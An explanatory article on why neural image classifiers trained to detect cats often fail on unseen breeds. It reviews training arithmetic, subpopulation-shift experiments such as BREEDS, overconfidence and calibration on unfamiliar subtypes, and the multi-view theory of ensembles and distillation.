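# Why an image classifier trained to detect cats may recognise only some cats

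## How does a network learn to recognise cats from labelled pictures?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the adjustable numbers in these calculations, called weights. Nobody has managed to write down what all pictures of cats have in common, so people collect and label pictures, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels.

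A network trained in this way can label more than 90% of new pictures correctly but may still fail on a breed, pose or setting that its training pictures lacked. The category "cat" includes every domestic cat, and narrower kinds within it, such as Siamese cats, are its subtypes. A network often recognises some subtypes much better than others, partly because of the arithmetic of ordinary training.

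### From pixels to probabilities

ResNet-50, a network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), processes a picture through 50 layers of weights, one after another. Given a photograph of a tabby on a sofa, the software cuts out a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives the square as 150,528 numbers.

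The first layer slides 64 small filters across the square. Each filter is a grid of weights, seven pixels on a side. At each position, it multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the picture contains the pattern that the weights encode, such as an edge at a certain slope. Later layers apply further filters to the output of earlier ones. The grid of positions shrinks from 112 by 112 after the first layer to 7 by 7 at the end, while the amount of numbers at each position grows from 64 to 2,048. The network then averages each of the 2,048 numbers over the 49 remaining positions. The resulting list is the picture's representation.

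The patterns that determine these numbers are the network's features. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, showed what an older network, GoogLeNet, detects at successive depths in one photograph of a puppy and a kitten: simple combinations of edges, then textures and three-dimensional structure, then ears, snouts, heads and legs. The longer article, also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), warns that these words simplify what the network detects. GoogLeNet has several "floppy ear" detectors, which respond to slightly different degrees of droop, lengths of ear and surroundings, and a network may also detect patterns for which people have no name. GoogLeNet is also easier to describe than most networks, because its parts correspond to human ideas unusually often.

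The last layer has 2,048 weights for each label, one for each number in the representation. To score "tabby", it multiplies each number by its tabby weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A feature raises a label's score if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. A floppy ear, for example, raises the score of "Labrador retriever".

Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities. With K labels, and a score z for each, the probability of label j is

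$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Dive into Deep Learning's textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* works this through for a picture with scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the network answers "chicken" with a confidence of 0.69. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three scores would change nothing. The probabilities must also add up to 1 across the available labels, even if the picture is of a teapot and the only labels are cat, chicken and dog. If a cat has few of the features that the network associates with cats, the other labels receive more of the probability.

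### How a picture changes the weights

The weights start out random, so the first answers are guesses. To improve them, the training procedure needs a measure of how wrong each answer is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{right}}$$

The loss is near 0 when that probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The procedure then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. He and colleagues averaged the gradient over 256 pictures per step and took up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through their 1.28 million training pictures.

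Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the label scores, minus the right label's score. The slope of the logarithm term with respect to any score is that label's predicted probability. So the gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong label's score is that label's predicted probability, and for the right label's score it is the predicted probability minus 1.

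| Probability given to the right label | Loss | Gradient on the right label's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | −0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The minus sign means that raising the score lowers the loss. The gradient for a cat picture with a probability of 0.99 is a fiftieth the size of the gradient for one at 0.50. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two labels, "cat" and "not cat", and one step subtracts the gradient directly from the scores. That step raises a cat picture's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.99 to 0.9902 if it starts at 0.99.

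The gradients of the inner layers' weights shrink too, because every weight's gradient contains these score gradients as factors. Language models use the same loss to predict the next word. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a work on these models, states the general rule that the gradient contains a factor of 1 minus the right answer's probability, so it vanishes as that probability approaches 1.

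A network can do without a surprising number of its easy pictures. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) proved that, at any single step, removing one training picture changes the rate of learning on any other picture by at most a constant times the size of the removed picture's gradient. They then scored the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with ten labels, by how far the predicted probabilities were from the label early in training, averaged over ten networks. When they removed the half with the smallest errors and trained new networks on the rest, accuracy on new pictures did not fall.

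The easy pictures still matter, though. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, repeated the test with a different network and could remove about 40% of CIFAR-10 with almost no loss in performance. But when they removed nearly everything, networks trained on a random remnant beat networks trained on the pictures with the highest scores. An easy picture of a tabby is redundant only while the training set contains many others like it. Paul and colleagues saw a similar collapse under extreme pruning and suspected that entire subpopulations had dropped out of the training set. A cat detector may therefore become much worse at recognising a rare breed if the last few pictures of it are removed, even though it gains almost nothing from a hundredth near-identical tabby.

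### What a test score can and cannot measure

A network with enough weights can memorise its training pictures, so high accuracy on them is little evidence that it can recognise cats in new ones. Researchers therefore divide their pictures into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. They then measure accuracy as the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly.

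The procedure assumes that the test pictures are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as Freese and Theunissen spell out. Under that assumption, the test score is a fair estimate of performance on further pictures from that distribution, but it does not measure performance on any others. If someone gathers cat photographs from a source that contains no Sphynx, a hairless breed, and splits them at random into training and test sets, neither set will contain a Sphynx. The test therefore cannot show whether the network recognises the breed, and adding more test pictures from the same source would not change that.

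A detector can fail on a subtype almost unnoticed even when the test set includes it. For example, a test set might contain 500 pictures of cats and 500 of other things, with Sphynxes in 30 of the cat pictures. If a detector recognises only 6 of the Sphynxes, misses 11 of the 470 other cats and mistakes 15 of the other things for cats, it makes 50 mistakes and its accuracy is 95%. Recall, the share of real cats that the detector recognises, shows the failure more clearly when it is calculated for each subtype. It is 93% overall, but 20% for Sphynxes and almost 98% for the other cats. Deleting the Sphynxes from the test set would raise the accuracy to 97.3% without improving the detector.

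In a real case from medical imaging, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, re-examined a network that found hip fractures in X-rays with a recall of 0.981. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures into subtypes. Recall was 0.900 on the 38 subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the total but accounted for roughly four of the twelve or so misses. This gap is much smaller than in the Sphynx example and is based on few cases, but nobody could have seen it from the overall recall. A network can also do well on a rare subtype. In a second set of X-rays, pictures showing metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the network did better on them than on abnormal cases in general, presumably because a metal plate is hard to overlook.

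### ImageNet and its five cats

Much of the evidence on image classifiers comes from one collection, ImageNet. It had over 3 million labelled pictures in 2009, when earlier collections held tens of thousands, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) recounts. Most researchers use the part made for a yearly contest, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. Since 2012 this part has had 1,000 labels and 1,281,167 training pictures, with between 732 and 1,300 for each label. It also has a validation set of 50 pictures per label, for checking progress, and a test set of 100 per label. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so most researchers report scores on the validation pictures, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still does.

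The ImageNet organisers gathered the validation and test pictures the same way as the training pictures, using the same kinds of search-engine query. That was sensible for a contest, but it means that an ImageNet score, like a score on the Sphynx-free collection, doesn't measure how well a classifier recognises kinds of cat that are missing from the collected pictures.

ImageNet's official list of labels, *browse synsets*, contains five for domestic cats: tabby, tiger cat, Persian cat, Siamese cat and Egyptian cat. It has no label for cats in general, because the organisers chose the 1,000 labels so that none would include another. Anyone who wants a cat detector from an ImageNet classifier has to build it, for instance by adding up the five probabilities. Each label has 732 to 1,300 pictures, so the network trains on between 3,660 and 6,500 photographs labelled as domestic cats. The list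 also includes 120 dog breeds. Sphynx, Burmese and Maine Coon cats have no label, although some may appear under the five cat labels, since search engines and paid annotators determined which pictures each label received.

The list also contains lynx, cougar, leopard and tiger, as well as "Madagascar cat", which is a lemur. A detector can miss a real cat, such as a Sphynx, which lowers its recall, or it can accept something that is not a cat, which lowers its precision, the share of its "cat" answers that are right. If the detector answers "cat" whenever the probability exceeds some threshold, lowering the threshold catches more Sphynxes but also lets in more lynxes. A program that calls everything a cat has perfect recall but is useless, so a recall figure needs a count of false alarms beside it. It is harder to notice that a network has learned only part of the category than that it has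 drawn the category too wide, because the gap shows up only when the network is tested on a picture of the kind of cat it misses.

### What the loss leaves open

Training minimises the average loss over the training pictures, so the loss depends only on those pictures. If none of them shows a Sphynx, two networks can reach the same training loss even though one recognises every Sphynx and the other recognises none, and the loss provides no basis for choosing between them.

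Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* explains this geometrically. A greyscale picture of 50 by 50 pixels is a list of 2,500 numbers, or a point in a space of 2,500 dimensions. Training shifts a boundary in that space until the known cats lie on one side and the known non-cats on the other. The training pictures constrain the boundary only where they lie, so it may run almost anywhere else. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) shows mathematically that, in its model of how labelled data arise, minimising average loss can leave performance arbitrarily poor on subtypes that are present but scarce.

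The loss contains no term for a tabby outside the training set, yet trained networks recognise new tabbies very well, because some of the features they learn from the training cats also apply to other cats. Experiments are needed to measure how far this extends. Researchers find that when they leave whole breeds out of training, recognition of those breeds drops.

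## What happens when a cat detector meets breeds it was not trained on?

A network that correctly labels about 90% of new pictures showing subtypes from its training set often labels only 40 to 60% correctly when they show other subtypes of the same categories. It also gives many of its wrong answers with high confidence, so its user gets little warning.

### Training on half the subtypes and testing on the rest

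Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, used ImageNet to test how classifiers handle unfamiliar subtypes. They grouped ImageNet's narrow labels into broader categories and randomly split each category's labels into two halves. They trained networks to name the broad category using pictures from one half, then tested them on pictures from the other. For instance, a network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers, then have to label Dalmatians. Researchers call this a subpopulation shift because the category stays the same and only its subtypes change. All the pictures come from one collection, so a fall in accuracy is unlikely to reflect a change in how people gathered or labelled them.

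Santurkar and colleagues had to do some of the grouping by hand. ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and things with related meanings need not look alike. "Umbrella" and "roof", for example, both come under "covering". WordNet also divides dogs far more finely than cats, with a dog branch 25 times the size of the cat branch. They therefore removed groups whose members have no common appearance and moved categories of similar breadth, such as dogs and cats, to the same level.

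One of their four tasks, Living-17, has 17 kinds of animal with four subtypes each. For "domestic cat", the random draw put tiger cats and Egyptian cats in the training half and Persian and Siamese cats in the test half. ResNet-50 correctly labelled 92.4% of new pictures of subtypes from the training half, but only 58.2% of pictures of the unseen subtypes. Guessing among 17 categories would give about 6%, which suggests that much of what the network learned carries over to unseen subtypes.

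The other three tasks gave similar results for ResNet-50:

| Task | Categories | Subtypes per category, seen and unseen | Accuracy on seen subtypes | Accuracy on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 and 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 and 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 and 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 and 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% |

The rows are hard to rank because the tasks differ in the number of categories, the number of training pictures and the breadth of each category. The "mammal" category in Entity-13, for example, has Siamese cats, ibexes and hippopotamuses in the training half and llamas, armadillos and beagles in the test half. Networks that did better on seen subtypes generally also kept a larger share of their accuracy on unseen ones, but the differences between networks are small compared with the gap between seen and unseen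 subtypes. On Living-17, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 scored 58.2%, 59.7% and 58.2% on unseen subtypes.

The held-out subtypes are unlikely to be simply harder to recognise, because the split was random. Santurkar and colleagues also trained networks on the held-out halves from the start, and those networks recognised the same subtypes much better. Even retraining only the last layer on the held-out subtypes recovered a good part of the lost accuracy.

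The 58.2% is an average over 17 categories, and none of the other figures is specific to cats either. The paper's charts include a bar for domestic cats but print no values. They show that accuracy on seen subtypes is fairly even across categories, while the drop on unseen subtypes varies widely. A score for cats alone would also have a margin of error of about ten points either way, because each category has only 100 of the 1,700 pictures of unseen subtypes.

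*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* shows that some pictures labelled "tiger cat" are of real tigers and small wild cats. A network trained on Living-17 therefore learns "domestic cat" partly from animals that are not domestic cats.

### How people did on the same pictures

A test like this would be unfair if people could not tell from the training pictures which category the held-out ones belonged to. To check this, Santurkar and colleagues showed each of a group of paid online workers 20 pictures from each of two unnamed categories, then asked them to sort 12 new pictures into the two groups. The workers did only slightly worse when the new pictures showed subtypes that were not in the first set, and on Living-17 and Entity-30 the difference was within the margin of error.

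Sorting pictures into two groups is easier than choosing among 17 labels, so the researchers gave their best network, DenseNet-121, the same two-way choice. It did better than the workers on seen subtypes but worse on unseen ones.

This comparison shows that the held-out pictures visibly belong with the others, so the network's errors are not due to arbitrary groupings. It does not show that people learn categories from fewer examples. The workers could still recognise a cat with the word "cat" hidden, and they had seen cats all their lives, probably including Persians and Siamese, whereas the network had only its training pictures.

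### Close and distant relatives

An unseen breed may look much like a familiar one or unlike any of them. To see how much this matters, Santurkar and colleagues replaced the random splits in Entity-13 and Entity-30 with deliberate ones. In the easier version, the seen and unseen subtypes shared a parent in the hierarchy, so each unseen subtype had a close relative in the training set. In the harder version, the seen and unseen subtypes came from separate branches.

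Accuracy on seen subtypes was about the same across splits, but accuracy on unseen subtypes varied a great deal and was lowest for the harder split. A single accuracy figure for unseen subtypes therefore depends on which subtypes the tester holds back. A cat detector trained on several short-haired breeds would probably recognise another short-haired breed more reliably than a Sphynx, although these experiments did not test this.

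### A larger test with a score for cats

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, August 2026) reported a test with many more subtypes. It took its 25 categories from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which had reported a similar experiment before BREEDS. Hendrycks and Dietterich retrained the last layer of existing ImageNet classifiers to name the broad categories. They found that every network did noticeably worse on unseen subtypes and that no network design departed far from the common trend.

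In the 2026 version, the seen subtypes are 383 of the 1,000 contest labels. The unseen ones are 3,872 labels that are in the full ImageNet collection but not in the contest. Su and colleagues trained networks from random weights on up to about 489,000 pictures to name the 25 categories directly. ResNet-50 scored 91.0% on seen subtypes and 60.7% on unseen ones.

Unlike BREEDS, this study prints a result for each category. A category's accuracy here is the same as its recall. These are some of ResNet-50's results:

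| Category | Seen subtypes | Accuracy on seen subtypes | Accuracy on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| Primate | 12 | 94.7% | 62.0% |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3% | 49.7% |
| Cat | 5 | 89.7% | 67.0% |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% |
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9% | 17.3% |

The network missed about one cat in ten when it had trained on the subtype, and about one in three when it had not. Each category had 300 test pictures of unseen subtypes, so the 67.0% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. That figure may include small wild cats as well as pet breeds, because the WordNet entry that defines the category covers both.

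Big cats gave the most extreme result in the study. After training on three subtypes, the network recognised 96% of new pictures of those subtypes but only about 5% (16 of 300) of pictures of other subtypes. Big cats would have ranked among the network's better categories if it had been tested only on the three subtypes it was trained on.

### Confidence barely falls

A drop in accuracy does less harm if confidence drops with it, because a program can pass low-confidence answers to a person. Su and colleagues therefore also measured calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated classifier is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time.

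The usual measure of a mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers sorted a network's answers by confidence into 15 bins of equal width. In each bin, they took the difference between the average confidence and the accuracy, ignoring its sign. They then averaged these differences, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

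Here n is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. Suppose a detector gives 80 answers at 95% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 20 answers at 60% confidence, of which 10 are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 20 points in the first bin and 10 points in the second, so the error is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10, or 18 points.

The study compared five network designs on the 25 categories. AlexNet dates from 2012. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-50. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. ConvNeXt-T is a more recent network that uses filters, as the ResNets do. In each cell below, the first figure is for seen subtypes and the second for unseen ones.

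| Network | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.7 → 51.3 | 82.8 → 72.7 | 2.1 → 21.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 81.2 | 2.6 → 21.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.1 → 50.1 | 92.5 → 83.9 | 8.4 → 33.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 91.3 → 61.3 | 95.4 → 86.7 | 4.1 → 25.4 |

All five networks lost 29 to 34 points of accuracy but only 9 to 11 points of confidence. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 30.3 points and its confidence by 11.2. Newer designs did little to narrow the gap, and the transformer had the worst calibration. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a second run from different starting weights produced nearly the same gaps.

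ResNet-50's calibration error on unseen subtypes was 21.7 points, almost exactly the amount by which its average confidence exceeded its accuracy. The error would have been larger than that gap if the network had been underconfident in some confidence bins and overconfident in others, so it was overconfident at nearly every level. Half of its answers on unseen subtypes fell in the top bin, with confidence above about 93%.

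The calibration error for cats rose from 5.8 to 20.2 points, while for dogs it was 2.2 points. For big cats it reached 80.6 points, because the network was correct about 5% of the time but had an average confidence of about 86%.

Confidence also became a poorer guide to which individual answers were wrong. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time on seen subtypes, but 78% on unseen ones. A rule such as "send every answer below 90% confidence to a person" would therefore let more mistakes through.

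### Blurred pictures lower confidence more

Networks might become overconfident whenever they lose accuracy, whatever the cause. To test this, Su and colleagues degraded test pictures of seen subtypes in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths each. For each kind of damage, they estimated the strength at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on unseen subtypes, then compared how much its confidence fell in the two cases. They left out any kind of damage they could not match.

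When accuracy fell by the same amount, the network's confidence dropped by an average of 17.3 points on damaged pictures and 9.9 points on unseen subtypes. These averages cover four sets of pictures, and confidence dropped more on damaged pictures in each set. On Living-17, the drops were 19.0 and 8.9 points.

The way the last layer works probably explains this. Blur or noise weakens many features at once, so the label scores move closer together and the highest probability falls. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar cat can still contain strong features, and some of them may count towards the wrong label. If "dog" has a clear lead, softmax turns that lead into high confidence, even when the animal is a cat. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

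### Correcting the confidence afterwards

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every label score by one fixed number, the temperature, before the softmax step. For the textbook picture, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability of "chicken" from 0.69 to 0.52, but the classifier's answer would stay the same.

Choosing a temperature requires labelled pictures, and these normally show only seen subtypes. When Su and colleagues used such pictures to choose one for ResNet-50 on the 25 categories, the calibration error on unseen subtypes fell only from 21.7 to 17.8 points. Using the unseen subtypes to choose the temperature, which a real user could not do, reduced that error to between 2 and 5 points across their datasets. But the same temperature made the network too cautious on seen subtypes, where the error rose to about 10 points.

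A program could apply a higher temperature only to unfamiliar subtypes if it could tell which pictures showed them. Low confidence was a weak signal. On the three ImageNet tasks, a confidence threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of pictures of seen subtypes caught 12 to 16% of pictures of unseen ones. Su and colleagues also measured how far each picture's representation lay from those of the training categories. This distance identified unseen subtypes no better than chance, and pictures of them looked slightly less unusual than pictures of seen ones. They suggest that training on broad labels alone pulls the subtypes of a category together in the representation, so an unseen subtype looks like the familiar ones.

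### Why some categories hold up better

The gap was much smaller on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi identified by species. Su and colleagues used 25 biological orders, which are broad groups such as beetles, as categories. They trained the networks on 3,427 species and tested them on 3,427 others from the same orders. Accuracy fell by 7.4 to 12.8 points across the five networks, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.2% to 63.6%. Confidence still fell by less than accuracy, from 86.6% to 82.9% for ResNet-50.

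One reason may be that the training set had about 137 species per category on average, against two subtypes in Living-17, which gives an unseen species a better chance of resembling a seen one. But iNaturalist differs from ImageNet in other ways too, and ResNet-50 was less accurate on iNaturalist's seen species, so this comparison cannot show whether the number of species is the cause.

Within the 25 ImageNet categories, those with more seen subtypes were also less overconfident on unseen ones. The rank correlation was −0.82, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. A controlled experiment supports a causal link. Su and colleagues kept the number of training pictures per category fixed and spread them over one, two, three or four subtypes:

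| Seen subtypes per category | Accuracy on unseen subtypes | Rise in ECE from seen to unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 30.6 points |
| 2 | 35.9% | 28.9 points |
| 3 | 44.4% | 23.8 points |
| 4 | 45.8% | 22.6 points |

So for a fixed number of cat photographs, training on several breeds should help more than training on many pictures of one. Most of the accuracy gain came by the third subtype, and four subtypes are too few to show where the benefit ends. The number of subtypes seen in training also doesn't predict the result for a particular category. Results on unseen subtypes were better for cats, with five seen subtypes, than for vegetables, with eleven. How varied the unseen subtypes are presumably matters too.

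Researchers could use biological classification to test closeness more finely, by comparing unseen species that share a genus with a training species to those that share only a family or an order. Su and colleagues mention this possibility but report no results by distance, so the easier and harder splits in BREEDS remain the better evidence on closeness.

### What changes with a pretrained network

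The main results in BREEDS and the 2026 study come from networks that started from random weights and learned only broad labels such as "cat" and "bear". Someone building a cat detector would more often start from a pretrained network, one already trained on a large general dataset.

Su and colleagues compared a network trained from scratch with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow labels. They froze the pretrained network's inner layers and trained only a new last layer to name the 25 categories. The unseen subtypes were still new to this network because none of them is among the 1,000 labels. Its accuracy was 28.0 points lower on unseen subtypes than on seen ones, compared with 30.3 points lower for the network trained from scratch, so pretraining narrowed the recognition gap by only 2.3 points.

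Pretraining had a larger effect on confidence, which now fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. The rise in calibration error from seen to unseen subtypes shrank from 19.2 to 12.8 points. For each point of accuracy lost, the pretrained network's confidence fell by nearly the same amount on unseen subtypes (0.52 points) as on damaged pictures (0.56). For the network trained from scratch, the figures were 0.37 and 0.76. The pretrained network's representation also made unseen subtypes easier to spot. A picture of an unseen subtype looked more unusual than a picture of a seen one 75% of the time, up from 45%.

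Learning narrow labels does not seem to be enough to produce this improvement. As another control, Su and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the narrow labels of the seen subtypes in BREEDS, then froze them and added a last layer for the broad categories. The rise in calibration error changed by less than 6 points in either direction, and hardly at all for ResNet-50 on Living-17. The wider range of pictures in pretraining is therefore the more likely cause, although the researchers did not directly separate its effect from that of narrow labels. They also did not test vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text and usually from far larger collections than ImageNet.

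## Why does training end before the network has learned every sign of a cat?

Most pictures of a cat contain several features that would each be enough to identify it, such as pointed ears and a whiskered muzzle. A network that relies on one of them can label nearly all its training pictures correctly. Once it does, its weights change so little that it may never learn the others.

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) turned this idea into a mathematical theory and proved it for a simple type of network. They call data "multi-view" when most pictures contain more than one sufficient feature.

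### A worked example with ears and muzzles

Their illustration has two labels with two features each. For a cat detector, let the labels be "cat" and "dog", and let the cat features be pointed ears and a whiskered muzzle. Both are visible in 80% of the cat pictures. Another 10% show only the ears, perhaps because the cat is facing away from the camera. The last 10% show only the muzzle, as with a Scottish Fold, a breed whose ears fold flat. The dog pictures follow the same split, with floppy ears and a long snout as the features. Each picture also contains one feature of the other label at a tenth of full strength. For example, a fold of fur on a cat might slightly resemble a floppy ear.

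Suppose the network learns the pointed ears first. It soon labels 90% of the cat pictures correctly: the 80% that show both pointed ears and a muzzle, and the 10% that show the ears but no muzzle. As its confidence in these answers rises, the gradients from these pictures shrink. Most of them also show a muzzle, but they no longer change the weights enough for the network to learn it.

The network still gets the muzzle-only pictures wrong, so their gradients stay large. It could fix these errors by learning the muzzle. But each picture also contains accidental details, such as the pattern of a particular carpet, and when few muzzle-only pictures are left, the network memorises those details instead. Training accuracy reaches 100%. A new picture of a Scottish Fold has different accidental details, so the network gets it wrong, and accuracy on new pictures is only 90%. (Memorised pictures can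 sometimes help with new ones that closely resemble them, but in this theory they do not.)

The memorising step depends on only a few pictures being left. In the theorem's example settings, a dataset with k categories has about k^0.2 single-feature pictures per category, which is about four when k is 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li state that the result also holds for training sets of other sizes. Still, their argument gives little reason to expect memorisation if the network has thousands of muzzle-only cats to learn from.

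### How the starting weights decide

Nothing in the example favours the ears over the muzzle. But the starting weights are random, so the network responds slightly more strongly to one feature than the other even before training.

A small lead grows quickly in the network that Allen-Zhu and Li analysed. While a filter's response z to a feature is small, its output is proportional to the fourth power of z. The slope of that output is proportional to the cube of z, and so is the speed at which training increases the response. Leaving out constants, and writing z₀ for the response at the start:

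$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z^3, \qquad z(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/z_0^2 - 2t}}$$

Suppose the response to ears starts at 0.011 and the response to muzzles at 0.010. Under this formula, by the time the response to ears reaches infinity, the response to muzzles has risen only to 0.024. In the actual network the growth levels off, because the output grows linearly with z once z is large and the gradients shrink as confidence rises. By then the network recognises cats by their ears, and its response to muzzles is too weak to matter.

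If the two features are equally strong, a network is equally likely to learn either one. The chance that ten separately trained networks all learn the same one is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. In a dataset with 1,000 such categories, all ten networks would learn the same feature in about two of them.

### What averaging and copying recover

An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, so it can classify a picture correctly even if most of them have not learned the relevant feature. If a cat picture shows only a muzzle, and two of ten networks have learned that feature, those two each give "cat" a score of 1 and the other eight give it 0, for an average of 0.2. The faint trace of a dog in the picture adds at most 0.1 to any network's "dog" score, so the "dog" average is at most 0.1 and the ensemble classifies the picture as a cat.

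Let μ be the share of pictures that show only one feature, which is 20% in the example. A single network gets half of them wrong, so its error is μ/2. If one network with the right feature is enough for an ensemble to classify a picture correctly, an ensemble of n networks fails only when all n have learned the other feature, so its average error is μ/2ⁿ. For ten networks, that is about 0.001μ.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved bounds of this kind for four ways of training, all of which reach 100% accuracy on the training pictures. A distilled network copies the output probabilities of the ensemble, while a self-distilled network copies those of one other network of the same design. The theorems assume a very large number of categories, so the last column, which sets μ to 20%, only gives a sense of scale.

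| Network | Error on new pictures | Error if μ is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Ensemble | at most 0.001μ | at most 0.02% |
| Distilled from the ensemble | at most 0.001μ | at most 0.02% |
| Self-distilled | at most 0.26μ | at most 5.2% |

The self-distilled network learns both its own features and those of the network it copies. Two networks learn different features half the time, so self-distillation cuts the error from about μ/2 to about μ/4. This result requires the extra assumption that the two features are about equally strong.

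Copying the ensemble helps because it gives the distilled network different labels, even though that network is no larger than the others and trains on the same pictures. An ordinary "hard" label for a cat picture is 100% cat. A "soft" label is the ensemble's full set of probabilities, such as 87% cat and 13% dog.

A picture of a cat may also contain a faint trace of a dog's snout. In Allen-Zhu and Li's simplified figures, a network that has learned floppy ears but not snouts gives such a picture scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". An ensemble that has learned both dog features gives 2 and 0.1. Softmax turns these scores into dog probabilities of 11.9% and 13.0%. The hard label would only push the dog probability lower. To match the ensemble, the network has to learn to respond to the snout, even though it already labels the picture correctly. It can learn the missing cat feature in the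 same way, from dog pictures that contain a faint trace of a cat's muzzle.

### Tests on real pictures

Allen-Zhu and Li tested these predictions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels. They trained each design ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They also trained ten networks jointly, as one large network that averages their outputs. Here is the accuracy on new pictures for three of their six designs. A "-2" at the end of a name means the layers are twice as wide.

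| Network | Single | Ensemble of ten | Ten trained jointly | Distilled | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.0% | 81.5% | 73.0% | 79.2% | 79.1% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |

The ensembles gained about five points, although every network had already reached about 100% on its training pictures. A few bad training runs cannot explain the gain, because accuracy varied by less than half a point between seeds. Size cannot explain it either, because the jointly trained networks had as many weights as the ensembles but did worse than a single network. In the widest designs, where memory limits allowed joint training of only four to six networks, the joint network did about as well as a single one. According to the multi-view theory, once one part of a joint network has learned the ears, the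 whole network's loss falls and the other parts stop learning.

The theory predicts that distillation recovers nearly all of the ensemble's advantage. In experiments, it recovered 40% for ResNet-34 and up to 84% for wider networks. Allen-Zhu and Li also combined ten distilled networks into a new ensemble. For ResNet-34, this added 2.0 points to the accuracy of one distilled network, compared with 5.2 points for an ensemble of ordinary networks. The distilled networks were therefore more alike than ordinary ones, as the theory predicts, but they still differed.

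Ensembles of linearised networks seem to help simply because they have more features to combine. In this approximation, the random starting weights fix the features, and training only changes how the network combines them. On CIFAR-100, one linearised network scored 31.9%, an ensemble of ten scored 38.3%, and joint training scored 41.5%. Distillation scored 31.4%, so it recovered none of the ensemble's gain. With ordinary networks, joint training did worse than the ensemble and distillation recovered some of the gain, which suggests that the advantage of their ensembles depends on which features each network learns.

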